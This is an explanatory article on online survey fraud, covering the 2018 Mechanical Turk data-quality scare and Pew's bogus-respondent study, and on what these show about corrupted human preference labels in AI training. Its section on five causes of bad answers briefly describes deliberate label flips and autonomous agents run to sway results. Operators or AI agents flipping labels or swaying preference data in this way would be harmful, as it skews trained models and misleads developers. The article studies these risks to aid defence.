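# Online survey fraud and what it teaches about corrupted human feedback for AI

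## How surveys and AI training both rely on paid online workers

Online survey fraud means taking payment for survey answers that are not what the buyer believes they are. The respondent may live in another country, or may have skipped reading the questions, lied to qualify, or let a chatbot answer. Psychologists, pollsters and market researchers all buy answers online, and they have worried seriously about the problem since 2018, when large numbers of bad answers appeared on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Companies that build AI chatbots buy human judgement in much the same way. They pay people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and use those choices in training.

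A survey worker may be asked how much she trusts the courts, and a labeller (a person paid to judge AI outputs) may be asked which of two replies is more helpful. In both cases the buyer pays a stranger by the task for a judgement that has no external right answer. The lack of a right answer is why the buyer wants the judgement, and also why the buyer cannot mark it as correct or incorrect. The contamination rate of such a dataset is the share of answers or labels that do not express the judgement of the person they are supposed to come from.

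### How a crowdsourcing platform works

Mechanical Turk became the model for this kind of work. Amazon advertised it for both survey participation and machine learning. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers. The site shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

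A buyer, or "requester", split a job into small tasks. In an example from Amazon's guide, sorting 10,000 images becomes 10,000 tasks, and hundreds of people can work on them at once. A worker accepted a task, did it in a web browser and submitted the result. The requester then either approved the result, which released the payment, or rejected it. If the requester did nothing for 30 days, the system approved the work. For subjective questions, a requester could give the same task to several workers and compare their replies.

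Requesters could also restrict who saw a task. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists filters for country or US state, for the number of tasks a worker had completed, and for the percentage of past work that requesters had approved, with 95% as the sample threshold. Both the country and approval filters had weaknesses. The country filter used an attribute of the worker's account, so it was only as reliable as the match between the account and the person using it. The approval rate stood at 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions. It would probably not fall much for someone who mostly did opinion work either, because a requester has few grounds for rejecting an opinion, compared with a wrong answer about the colour of a car.

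Among the platforms still open, Prolific shows the overlap most plainly. Its home page offers paid participants to both academic researchers and AI developers, and it sells AI laboratories what it calls "alignment and preference data". According to Prolific's *For gaps that automation can't fix*, the company has more than 300,000 verified participants in at least 38 countries. Entry is stricter than it was on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's *Product Updates* describe over 50 identity and behaviour checks, which 55% of applicants pass.

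Other large suppliers of labels include Scale AI, Surge AI and Labelbox. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) point out that labelling platforms often recruit much as opt-in surveys do, by letting people sign themselves up instead of drawing them at random from a population. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and linguists for specialised labelling. Evidence from surveys probably applies less to those experts than to workers on the open platforms.

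### From a preference label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open models, describes the standard method. A model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller chooses between them. The recorded choice is called a preference label. On some interfaces, labellers also rate how strong their preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training.

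Next, the developer trains a reward model on the labels. This is usually a second copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this method standard in 2022, this stage used about 33,000 prompts. Once trained, a reward model can score any answer, including the great majority that no person will read.

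The last step uses the scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler option is selection, which means generating several answers, keeping the one with the highest score, and showing it to the user or training on it. Other methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the labelled pairs. Bad labels matter in these methods too, because the language model learns from them directly.

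What connects labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two things. Each answer has a score s, and the chance that a labeller prefers A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the chance of a vote for A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 3 gives A about 95 labels in 100.

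Training does the reverse, starting with the recorded choices and finding the scores that minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to each choice. At a score difference of 1, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. Each label for A pushes the difference wider with a force of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), and each label for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, the pushes cancel and the difference stays at 1.

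The formula therefore allows for the 27 dissenting labels. But the result is the same whether all 27 people honestly preferred B or some of them clicked without reading. If random clicking brings the split closer to even, the fitted score difference shrinks.

### What people still label in 2026

RLHF drew the most attention when ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside two other methods. Instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output without using a labeller's opinion, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known.

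Where no such check exists, developers can ask another AI model to make the comparison. In 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than one cent. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without verifiable rewards.

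Some developers now buy no new human labels for this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing open reward model to generate every reward in the RLHF run. That saves money, but any fault in a reused reward model passes to each model trained with it.

AI developers still use human labels. In the 2026 system card for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it gives no quantities. Lambert reports that companies often regard human data as a major technical advantage, and expects that AI feedback will never fully replace it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, explains that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain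 quality because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) deals with the case where cheap AI labels outnumber human ones, and it defines the bias of the AI labels as their departure from human preferences. If a developer uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels, a bad human label does more damage than its share of the total would suggest. Outsiders have little means of judging how good the human labels are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methods sections gave no figures for how much labellers agreed.

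### Five causes of a bad answer

The cause of bad answers largely determines whether their errors cancel out. Random errors spread across the options and mostly weaken the signal from honest answers. Directional errors push results the same way, and collecting more answers from the same source does not remove them.

Carelessness is the most ordinary cause, since workers are paid the same whether or not they read the question. If they click at random, each of two options gets half the choices and the errors are random. In practice, though, careless workers have habits. Survey researchers have long known of satisficing (settling for the first answer that seems good enough) and acquiescence (agreeing with whatever statement is in the question). Eckman and colleagues suspect that labelling may be even more exposed to such problems because it is so repetitive. Shuffling the options makes some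 habits harmless, such as always picking the left-hand answer, because the resulting errors are random. Shuffling doesn't help with labellers who always pick the longer answer, because they will pick it wherever it appears on the screen, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

People who lie about their identity or location may still answer sincerely, but their answers come from the wrong group. For example, a worker abroad may answer as an American, or a person with no medical training may join a panel of nurses. Whether this skews the results in one direction depends on how much the real group differs from the claimed one on the question asked. For many questions the difference may be close to zero. But when a survey tries to count people with a rare trait, false claims to have it all push the count up.

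An AI-assisted response is an answer that a person submits but a chatbot wholly or partly supplied. Errors in these responses should lean in a consistent direction. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats chatbot output as a "cheap signal", which takes little effort to obtain and tends to correlate strongly across workers. Two labellers who consult the same chatbot will often agree, and their agreement looks like reliability to the buyer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. A buyer whose labellers secretly use chatbots has paid a dollar for AI preference data while believing it to be human.

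An autonomous survey agent uses a language model to complete the whole survey without any human judgement. Its errors should be biased in the same direction as the underlying model, for the same reason as before. But one operator can run many copies and instruct them all to favour a particular answer.

Such an instruction is already deliberate sabotage, which is meant to push results in a particular direction. A human saboteur can do the same by hand, for example by working out which answer is better and then choosing the other. This produces a label flip, meaning a label recorded as the opposite of the true preference. Zhang and colleagues consider strategies like this, where the cheat first does the honest work and then distorts the result, complex and impractical for ordinary workers. That seems right for people who only want the fee, but it seems less likely to hold for anyone with a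 stake in the outcome, such as a supporter of one candidate or one AI company.

### Questions with a known answer

Buyers try to catch bad answers by mixing in a few questions whose right answers they already know. In surveys these are usually attention checks, such as an item that tells the respondent to select "strongly disagree". The equivalent for labelling is the gold pair, two AI answers for which the buyer has decided in advance which is better, perhaps because the other contains a plain factual error. Eckman and colleagues recommend that labellers pass a "gold set" before they start work. They say the common practice is to hand out written instructions, start labelling immediately and check quality afterwards.

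Someone who clicks at random will pass an attention check with five options one time in five, but will pass a gold pair, where the buyer has already decided which of two answers is better, half the time. A single gold pair is therefore very weak evidence of careful work. The chance of passing by luck falls to 1 in 32 with five gold pairs and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. Adding more pairs is less help against a labeller who pastes both answers into a capable chatbot, because gold pairs must be clear enough for the buyer to settle beforehand, and the chatbot will usually get clear pairs right.

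## The 2018 data quality scare on Amazon Mechanical Turk

On 7 August 2018 Max Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group for psychology researchers whether anyone else had noticed a drop in the quality of their Mechanical Turk data. Many had. *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018), a Monkey Cage article by the political scientist Ryan Kennedy and four co-authors, describes replies from scholars around the world, who reported respondents who contradicted themselves, nonsense in the boxes for written answers, and well-established experiments that suddenly gave odd results. In *Concerns About Bots on Mechanical Turk*, Moss and Litman note that the third reply suggested "maybe a machine?" as an explanation.

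### Why researchers suspected bots

Survey software usually records each respondent's rough location, estimated from their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). When researchers checked where their worst answers came from, the same few places kept appearing, including Niagara Square in Buffalo, New York, a lake in Kansas and a forest in Venezuela. Many of these respondents had answered an open question with "NICE" or "GOOD STUDY". It looked as if someone was running a program through many accounts, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Investigate Problems With MTurk Data* warned readers of possible bots.

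Tim Ryan, a political scientist, published an analysis of one affected dataset on 12 August. It came from an experiment he and Yanna Krupnikov had run in July about a fictional candidate for Congress called Mike Harper. Of the 1,097 responses, 68 had the same coordinates in Buffalo. Forty-seven of those 68 gave their age as exactly 30, although they had to type it into an empty box, and 46 of the 47 said they were male. All 47 rushed through a tedious timed sorting task so fast that their scores were unusable, compared with about 10% of respondents with unique coordinates who had unusable scores.

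Several accounts gave the same answer to a question about breakfast, word for word and at the same time, which suggested software. But other answers contained details that only someone who had watched the study's video could know. One mentioned that Harper had resigned, which happened in a version of the video that this account had not received. Ryan concluded that a single person or group was running many accounts with the help of a program, and that at least 9.38% of the responses were fraudulent. In hindsight, a few people sharing answers would explain much of this evidence without a program.

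Ryan also found that location was a poor filter. Twenty responses had the telltale "good" or "nice" but not the Buffalo coordinates. Dropping everyone who shared a location would have removed honest people too, because the software often gives neighbouring connections the same coordinates.

Moss and Litman were less alarmed. They worked for TurkPrime (now CloudResearch), a company that helped researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, and checked more than 100,000 studies in its records. In over 97% of them, no more than 2.5% of submissions shared a location. Ryan thought this understated the problem. The 97% figure covers every study in the database, but the rate of duplicate locations only started to climb in March 2018, so the figure is a weak guide to how common they were that summer.

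### Tests of the bot theory

The researchers Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson soon traced the bad answers to people outside the United States who were using virtual private servers. A virtual private server is a rented computer in a data centre, or "server farm". A worker in Caracas can open the survey through a server in Buffalo, and the survey software records the location as Buffalo. Hundreds of people can rent space in the same building, which explains the repeated coordinates. The team announced their paper in a comment on Ryan's website, writing, "we find no evidence of bots".

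TurkPrime then tested the people behind these addresses. In September 2018, Moss and Litman reported in *After the Bot Scare* that about 60 of the suspicious locations belonged to server farms. They used the company's records to pick 560 workers who had sent more than 80% of their work through server farms, and invited them to a $2 survey. Just over 140 took part. For comparison, 100 workers with ordinary connections took the same survey.

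Two items tested for software. One was a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that people solve easily but simple programs fail. The other was a honeypot, a second answer box invisible on the screen but present in the page's code, so that only a program would fill it in. Everyone in both groups passed both tests. This is good evidence that a person was at the keyboard, though someone could have solved the CAPTCHA by hand and let a script fill in the rest.

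Other questions tested where the workers came from. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 95% of the ordinary workers called it that, while 89% of the server-farm workers called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English. (Kennedy and his co-authors later gave a lower figure for this test, a little over half.) Most of the server-farm workers also failed a four-question English test that 96% of the others passed. They took nearly twice as long to finish the survey, which makes sense for people reading a second language or working on several surveys at once, but not for a program built to earn money quickly.

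The server-farm workers weren't answering entirely at random. Moss and Litman asked all participants to estimate the height of Mount Everest after seeing a figure that was far too low or far too high. People's estimates usually drift towards a figure they have just seen, and the server-farm workers' estimates did too, though less strongly. The workers did much worse on a 44-item personality questionnaire to which the researchers had added items with reversed meanings, such as "tends to be disorganized" to match "tends to be organized". More than half answered no more consistently than if they had clicked at random.

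TurkPrime had a commercial interest in this result, since it was selling tools that block server farms. CloudResearch still has one, and its page *Connect* (2026) offers the company's own pool of respondents as a replacement for the closed Mechanical Turk. But researchers with nothing to sell also failed to find bots. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) reports two surveys from August and September 2018 in which only six of more than 2,000 people stopped at the CAPTCHA. The political scientists Douglas Ahler, Carolyn Roush and Gaurav Sood put a CAPTCHA in three surveys between 2018 and 2020, and everyone who saw it passed.

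Webb and Tangney (2022) revived the bot theory in *Too Good to Be True*, which estimated that at best 2.6% of a Mechanical Turk sample was valid and blamed bots for the bad data. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that this figure was unusually low and that researchers are responsible for quality control. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik objected that the sample included people who never finished, that the survey was long, dull and badly paid, and that real people often fail attention checks. The last point seems decisive against treating a failed check as proof of a bot.

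Litman's team checked most thoroughly who the respondents were. Their paper, *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026), reports four studies over five years and attributes most of the bad data to people outside the United States. When the team repeated the picture test, 96% of the problematic workers gave the Indian-English names. When a response looked automated, the team invited the respondent to a video call and met a person. They also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts. The work dates from 2018 to 2023, so it settles who was behind the 2018 scare but not who is behind bad data in 2026 surveys.

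### How much of the data was bad

Once Kennedy and colleagues knew that the culprits were people in other countries, they could count them in old data. They ran the IP addresses from 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents between 2013 and 2018, through a commercial service that flags foreign addresses and rented servers. For every survey, they had asked for workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 95%.

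In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a hidden or foreign IP address. The share was already over 15% in April 2015, three years before anyone raised the alarm. The older figure is less certain because IP addresses change hands and the team looked them up long afterwards. However, the lookup service said its error rates should have stayed about the same. Ahler, Roush and Sood found that about 18% of the addresses in two other 2015 studies looked suspicious.

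It is harder to say where the hidden respondents lived. Of the foreign workers who had apparently forgotten to switch on their server, about 18% were in Venezuela and 12% in India, but these workers may not be typical of the rest. Venezuela makes economic sense, because inflation there was heading towards one million percent and a survey paying 75 US cents was worth much more to someone in Caracas than in Ohio. Amazon asked American workers for bank and tax details, but a worker abroad could buy an account from an American or have a relative open one.

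Some Americans also hide their address for privacy, or answer surveys while travelling. To find out whether the flagged respondents really gave worse answers, Kennedy and colleagues ran a new survey on 22 August 2018, which 576 people completed. They avoided standard attention checks, which experienced workers recognise, and used five less obvious ones:

- whether the respondent's age matched the birth year chosen earlier
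- whether the city and state were a real place (one answer was "Texas, Texas")
- whether the respondent could later pick that city out of a list
- whether the respondent could say in a few words what the survey had asked them to do
- whether any closing comment was relevant and in intelligible English

Among respondents with ordinary American IP addresses, 2.8% failed at least one of the five checks. The rate was 23.9% for people using a rented server, which hid their location, and 32.0% for those with a foreign address. Still, about three-quarters of the people hiding their location passed every check, and these percentages imply that roughly a third of all failures came from respondents with ordinary addresses.

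Passing the checks didn't prove that someone was an American voter, though. Among valid respondents, the correlation between party and political ideology was 0.86 (a correlation of 1 would mean that either one perfectly predicts the other). It was only 0.45 among people using rented servers and 0.44 among openly foreign respondents. An American who calls herself very liberal is almost certainly a Democrat, but someone guessing at American politics from abroad may not know that the two go together. On four factual questions about politics, the rented-server group got 2.3 right, close to the valid respondents' 2.7, but took 135 seconds instead of 30. They were probably looking up the answers, which they couldn't do for party and ideology because those are opinions.

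A larger survey in September 2018, with 1,440 people, included two attention checks that told respondents which answer to give. Respondents with hidden, foreign or doubtful IP addresses made up 26.9% of the sample. Keeping only those who passed both checks would have reduced this share to 17.3%, but it would also have removed about 41% of the people with ordinary addresses. Inattention and false location overlap, but checking for one is a poor way to detect the other.

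### People who claimed rare traits

Ahler, Roush and Sood looked for a different kind of bad answer, from people who make things up for fun, which they called trolling. They asked respondents whether they had an artificial limb, were blind or partially sighted, were hard of hearing, or slept more than ten hours a night or fewer than four. They also asked whether the respondent or anyone in their immediate family belonged to a gang. Plenty of honest people have one of these uncommon traits but few have two, so the researchers flagged anyone who claimed two or more.

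They ran their first survey on 17 August 2018, ten days after Bai's question, with 2,000 respondents. About 20% had suspicious IP addresses, which were foreign, shared with another respondent or on a blacklist. About 6% claimed two or more rare traits. Counting respondents in both groups only once, about 25% of the sample was suspect.

In July 2020 the team ran a smaller survey with the same entry requirement, a 95% approval rate. By then Amazon had started asking American workers for official identification and shutting down sites that traded accounts. The share of suspicious addresses had halved to about 10%, but 21% of respondents claimed two or more rare traits. The share who said they used an artificial limb rose from just under 5% to 20%. In total, 27% of answers were suspect, about the same as in 2018.

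It isn't clear that this was trolling, because the rare-trait questions are much better for detecting false answers than for finding out why people gave them. Someone who says yes to everything, whether out of carelessness, poor English or the hope of qualifying for better-paid surveys, will also claim an artificial limb and a relative in a gang. Litman's team found that their problematic workers said yes more often than no, and Ahler and his co-authors acknowledge that inattention may explain many of their flags. Over 14% of respondents in 2020 did admit to giving humorous or insincere answers, up from about 9%, but a person who agrees with everything would admit to that too.

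The 27% may also be too low. The researchers asked people to write the day's date, and about 17% put the day before the month, which is unusual in the United States. These could be foreign workers whose hidden addresses the blacklists missed, or immigrants who still write dates the way they used to. Counting all of them and the people who wrote something that wasn't a date raises the suspect share to about 35%.

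### What the bad answers did to experiments

Many researchers used Mechanical Turk for experiments, in which chance decides who sees which version of a text or question. Here the damage from bad answers is easy to calculate. Suppose that among people who read the material, the average answer is a in the control group and a + τ in the treatment group, so that τ is the true effect. Suppose also that a share ε of respondents ignores the treatment and gives an average answer of m whichever version they see. Then:

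treatment average = (1 − ε)(a + τ) + εm

control average = (1 − ε)a + εm

difference = (1 − ε)τ

This shrinking of the measured effect is called attenuation. Random assignment puts about the same share of inattentive people in each group, so the m cancels out and the result is the same whether they click at random or always say yes.

TurkPrime's survey asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by flipping a switch or by pushing a man off a bridge. Most ordinary respondents would flip the switch but not push the man. The server-farm workers mostly said yes to both. Their answers were far from random, but because they did not differ between the two versions, including them would still pull the measured effect towards zero.

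A smaller effect needs a larger sample. Researchers can detect an effect only if it stands out from the chance variation in their averages, and that variation shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. If the effect falls to (1 − ε) of its true size, the chance variation has to fall by the same factor, so the sample must grow by 1/(1 − ε)². (This assumes that the inattentive answers are about as spread out as the others.) A researcher who could identify and remove the inattentive people would need to recruit only 1/(1 − ε) times as many. For a study that would need 1,000 attentive respondents to detect an effect of 10 points, the numbers are:

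| Share ignoring the treatment | Measured effect | Recruits needed if they stay in | Recruits needed if the researcher removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 1,235 | 1,111 |
| 25% | 7.5 points | 1,778 | 1,333 |
| 50% | 5 points | 4,000 | 2,000 |

At 25%, roughly the suspect share in 2018, the study needs almost 80% more people.

Real fraudulent respondents take in some of what they read, and Kennedy and colleagues measured how much. Their August survey asked people to judge six individuals from short descriptions, in nine treatment versions and a control. The researchers compared the nine effects among fraudulent respondents, identified by hidden or foreign IP addresses, with the same effects among valid respondents. When an effect was one point larger among valid respondents, it was only 0.284 points larger among fraudulent ones. Fraudulent respondents made up 16.7% of the sample,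 so the whole sample should have kept about 0.833 + 0.167 × 0.284, or 0.88, of the differences between treatments seen among valid respondents. The measured figure was 0.871.

That loss was too small to change the conclusions of the experiment. Its small size may also help explain why a problem already widespread in 2015 went unnoticed until 2018. If 15% of a sample ignores the treatment completely, an effect of 10 points shrinks to 8.5, which few researchers would find suspicious.

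Ahler, Roush and Sood found a bigger loss. In June 2020 they surveyed 1,503 people, this time without requiring any approval rate, and flagged about 38% of them. The survey gave real figures showing small falls in American unemployment and inflation during 2016. Half the respondents read that this happened while Barack Obama was president, and half that it happened while Republicans controlled Congress. People tend to rate the economy more favorably when their own party is in charge. Reading about their own party rather than the other raised ratings of the change in unemployment by 12.5 points on a 100-point scale among unflagged respondents, and by 5.3 points among flagged ones. For inflation, the effect was 9.1 points among unflagged respondents and close to zero among flagged ones.

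Averaged over the two questions, the flagged respondents reduced the measured effect by 28%. By the formula, a study with that much attenuation needs about 1.9 times as many people. The researchers flagged 38% of respondents, but the effect fell by less than that because some of those people did read the question. This is one reason to be careful with headline contamination rates, since a suspicious address or an odd pair of yes answers makes a bad response more likely but not certain.

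Random assignment is also needed for m to cancel. If a researcher wants to know what share of people hold an opinion, or whether two opinions go together, the inattentive answers stay in the result. Kennedy and colleagues thought such studies were more vulnerable than their own experiment, particularly studies of rare groups or behaviours.

### A market for lemons

Ahler, Roush and Sood also tried to explain why Mechanical Turk attracted so much bad work, using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Sellers know whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, so the average car for sale gets worse and the price falls further.

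Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use, for jobs with checkable answers, such as recognising patterns in images. With an opinion survey, the worker knows whether she has read the questions but the buyer usually can't tell, so careful and careless workers earn the same fee. Careless workers finish sooner and can take on more surveys, so careful workers earn less per hour.

Mechanical Turk's reputation system, the approval rate, was supposed to solve this problem, but researchers had good reasons to approve bad work. Checking answers takes time, while paying for a doubtful response usually costs a few cents. Workers who aren't paid may also complain on Turkopticon, a site where workers rate requesters, which can deter others from the researcher's next study. Many researchers therefore approved everything at once. This inflated approval rates, so a 95% threshold excluded few of the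 workers it was meant to screen out. All of Kennedy and colleagues' surveys used that threshold and still drew many responses from hidden or foreign IP addresses.

An individual researcher who runs two or three studies a year also has little reason to track down bad workers, since most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that manages its own panel has more reason to, because it surveys the same respondents repeatedly and loses customers if they are bad. Ahler and his co-authors found suspicious addresses in about 4% of a 2015 sample from one such company, Dynata, compared with about 18% on Mechanical Turk that year. On another, Lucid, the share was about 2% in 2019 and 2020. Those surveys had no rare-trait questions, so the comparison covers only false locations. They estimated that a minute of a valid respondent's time cost 7 to 10 cents on Mechanical Turk and about 10 cents on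 Lucid, which left little financial reason to choose Mechanical Turk.

The approval rate was still somewhat useful. About 38% of responses were suspect in the June 2020 survey, which set no minimum approval rate, and 27% in the July survey, which did (though it was also shorter and paid less). The number of completed tasks was a better guide to quality. Among July respondents who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, about 10% of answers were bad by the most pessimistic count, compared with 35% overall. Those workers also finished considerably faster than workers who had completed 500 to 1,000, so a researcher who recruits only such experienced workers may get people who can guess what the study is looking for.

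The lemons argument explains well why bad work could persist, but the evidence for a downward spiral is weaker. Amazon's reforms cut the share of foreign addresses by about 90% between 2018 and 2020, so the company could reverse at least part of the decline. A spiral also requires good workers to leave, and these surveys could not detect that because none of them followed the same workers over time.

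### The same survey from 2013 to 2022

Surveys from different years are hard to compare, because a longer or duller survey will get worse answers. The psychologists Michael Chmielewski and Sarah Kucker compared samples from before, during and after the summer of 2018. In 2020 they reported that data quality had declined since 2015 on several measures, with more incoherent written answers, more contradictions and more claims of impossible or highly unlikely experiences. They also found that researchers could limit the damage by screening out people who failed checks for these problems.

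Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, covered a longer period. They ran almost the same survey about social media and personal data four times, each time requesting American workers with a 95% approval rate. They counted faults in each response for wrong answers to two reading questions, blanks, nonsense and finishing in under six and a half minutes, and discarded responses with more than two faults. In 2022, two judges scored the responses separately and agreed on 241 out of 250.

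| Survey | Share unusable | Number unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (October) | 2.4% | 6 of 250 |
| 2018 (April) | 5.2% | 26 of 500 |
| 2019 (February) | 12.4% | 62 of 500 |
| 2022 (June) | 88.8% | 222 of 250 |

Marshall and colleagues blame this mainly on limited English, and think that most of the 2022 workers were trying to answer properly. Many of the mistakes do suggest effort. When asked to describe the last time they had removed something from a social network, almost 10% of respondents gave a time, such as "11:00 PM". For one reading question, respondents had to name the company where two characters in the survey, Greg and Homer, worked. The made-up name appeared four times in the text, but at least 17 people gave answers from *The Simpsons*. They had apparently typed the question into a search engine, which is more work than inventing an answer.

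In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020), Tim Ryan came to a harsher conclusion about similar workers, describing them as mostly clicking through surveys as fast as they can. The timings at least partly support Marshall and colleagues, since TurkPrime's server-farm workers took nearly twice as long as the others, and the suspect respondents in Ahler, Roush and Sood's first survey were also slower on average. But workers could also be slow because they had several surveys open at once. And a worker can try hard at each question while knowing that the survey is for Americans, in which case even sincere answers contaminate the buyer's data.

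Some accounts were not independent of each other. Five of them completed the sentence "Susie is looking for a job as a ..." with "women", a word that appears nowhere in the survey, and all five gave similar odd answers elsewhere. Another six pasted in pieces of Facebook's help pages and said that Greg and Homer worked in "health care", which they spelled three different ways. Marshall and colleagues couldn't tell whether one person held all the accounts or several people were helping each other, a question Ryan had also faced in 2018.

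The 88.8% figure probably overstates how bad Mechanical Turk was overall. It comes from one batch of 250 that filled in about two hours on a Monday afternoon, and the survey relied heavily on written answers, which expose poor English more than tick-boxes do. The researchers also did not require workers to have completed a minimum number of tasks. Even so, the same conditions had produced 12.4% three years earlier, a difference much too large to be chance.

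Attention checks would have missed many of the bad responses. Of the 222 responses that the team discarded in 2022, 69 had correct answers to both reading questions, as did 26 of the 28 good ones. A researcher who relied on those questions alone would have kept 95 responses, nearly three-quarters of them bad.

The bad answers also skewed the results toward agreement. The survey asked people to rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In 2013 the average ratings for different statements were up to 4.23 points apart, because people strongly supported some and strongly opposed others. In the raw 2022 data, every average was between 4.54 and 5.18, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Statements that earlier respondents had rejected, such as one saying that Facebook may sell its users' data to Amazon, now appeared to have mild public support.

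## Polls and a public consultation where false answers leaned one way

Unlike an experiment, an opinion poll has no control group to cancel out the bad answers. If those answers lean towards "yes", the poll can show support for something that almost nobody believes.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied this problem by comparing two ways of finding respondents. Most online polls are opt-in, meaning that people sign themselves up and earn money or rewards for each survey. For its own "address-recruited" panel, Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people who live there. They also answer online, but nobody can apply to join, so someone hoping to make money from surveys can't sign up once or repeatedly.

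### Respondents who approve of everything

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) surveyed six samples of at least 10,000 people each in March and April 2019 for *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. Three samples came from opt-in survey panels, two from panels recruited by address and one from a crowdsourcing platform. (The lead author is Courtney Kennedy of Pew, not Ryan Kennedy, who studied Mechanical Turk.)

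The team counted a respondent as bogus for doing any of four things: taking the survey more than once, reporting a home outside the United States, giving several written answers unrelated to the question, or expressing approval in all seven approval questions. Those questions covered Donald Trump (twice), Theresa May, Vladimir Putin, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Barack Obama's health care law, and few sincere people approve of all of them.

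The table gives the share of bogus respondents and two poll results, before and after the team removed them.

| Sample | Bogus | Country heading in the right direction | Favourable view of Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | 7% | 37% → 33% | 16% → 11% |
| Opt-in panel 1 | 6% | 39% → 37% | 13% → 12% |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 4% | 37% → 35% | 13% → 10% |
| Opt-in panel 3 | 6% | 38% → 36% | 15% → 12% |
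| Address-recruited panel 1 | 1% | 30% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Address-recruited panel 2 | 1% | 31% → 31% | 9% → 9% |

The bogus respondents in the study didn't answer along party lines, since 78% approved of Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obama's health care law. In the address-recruited samples, only 12% of people who approved of Trump also approved of the law.

These approval rates are partly circular, because approving of everything was one of the criteria for counting a respondent as bogus. But the lean remains when respondents who approved of everything are excluded. Among the others who took the survey more than once, 80% approved of the health care law and 42% had a favourable view of Putin. Among those who gave several irrelevant written answers, the figures were 71% and 32%. High-quality polls at the time put Putin's favourable rating at about 9%.

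Courtney Kennedy and colleagues suspected that the respondents who approved of everything assumed every survey was market research. When asked which big city they had grown up near, more than 150 respondents wrote "excellent", "great", "good" or something similar. To check whether people were just picking the first answer, the team shuffled the order of the options in a follow-up experiment. Those who approved of everything still chose the positive option.

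Results changed much less on questions without an obviously positive answer. In two of the opt-in panels, removing the bogus respondents made no difference to the result for which party people trusted more on the economy.

The usual checks missed most of the bogus respondents. One question told respondents to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did. About three-quarters passed both that check and a test for answering too fast. The people who failed such checks also had fairly ordinary political views, with between 51% and 58% approving of the health care law, compared with 56% of all respondents. A pollster who looked only at the people who failed could reasonably have concluded that bad respondents were harmless.

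### How a small share of false answers creates a finding

Suppose a share ε of respondents is bogus and says "yes" at a rate q, while everyone else says "yes" at the true rate p. The poll reports a mixture of the two:

reported share = (1 − ε)p + εq

If 2% of people hold a view, 5% of respondents are bogus, and the bogus ones say "yes" 80% of the time, the reported share is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80%, or 5.9%. That is nearly three times the true share, and about two-thirds of the "yes" answers come from bogus respondents.

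Subtracting p from the formula gives the error, which is ε(q − p). It depends on how far the bogus answers are from the honest ones, so the same 5% of bogus respondents does very different damage to different questions:

| True share | Reported share | Reported ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | – |
| 2% | 5.9% | 2.95 |
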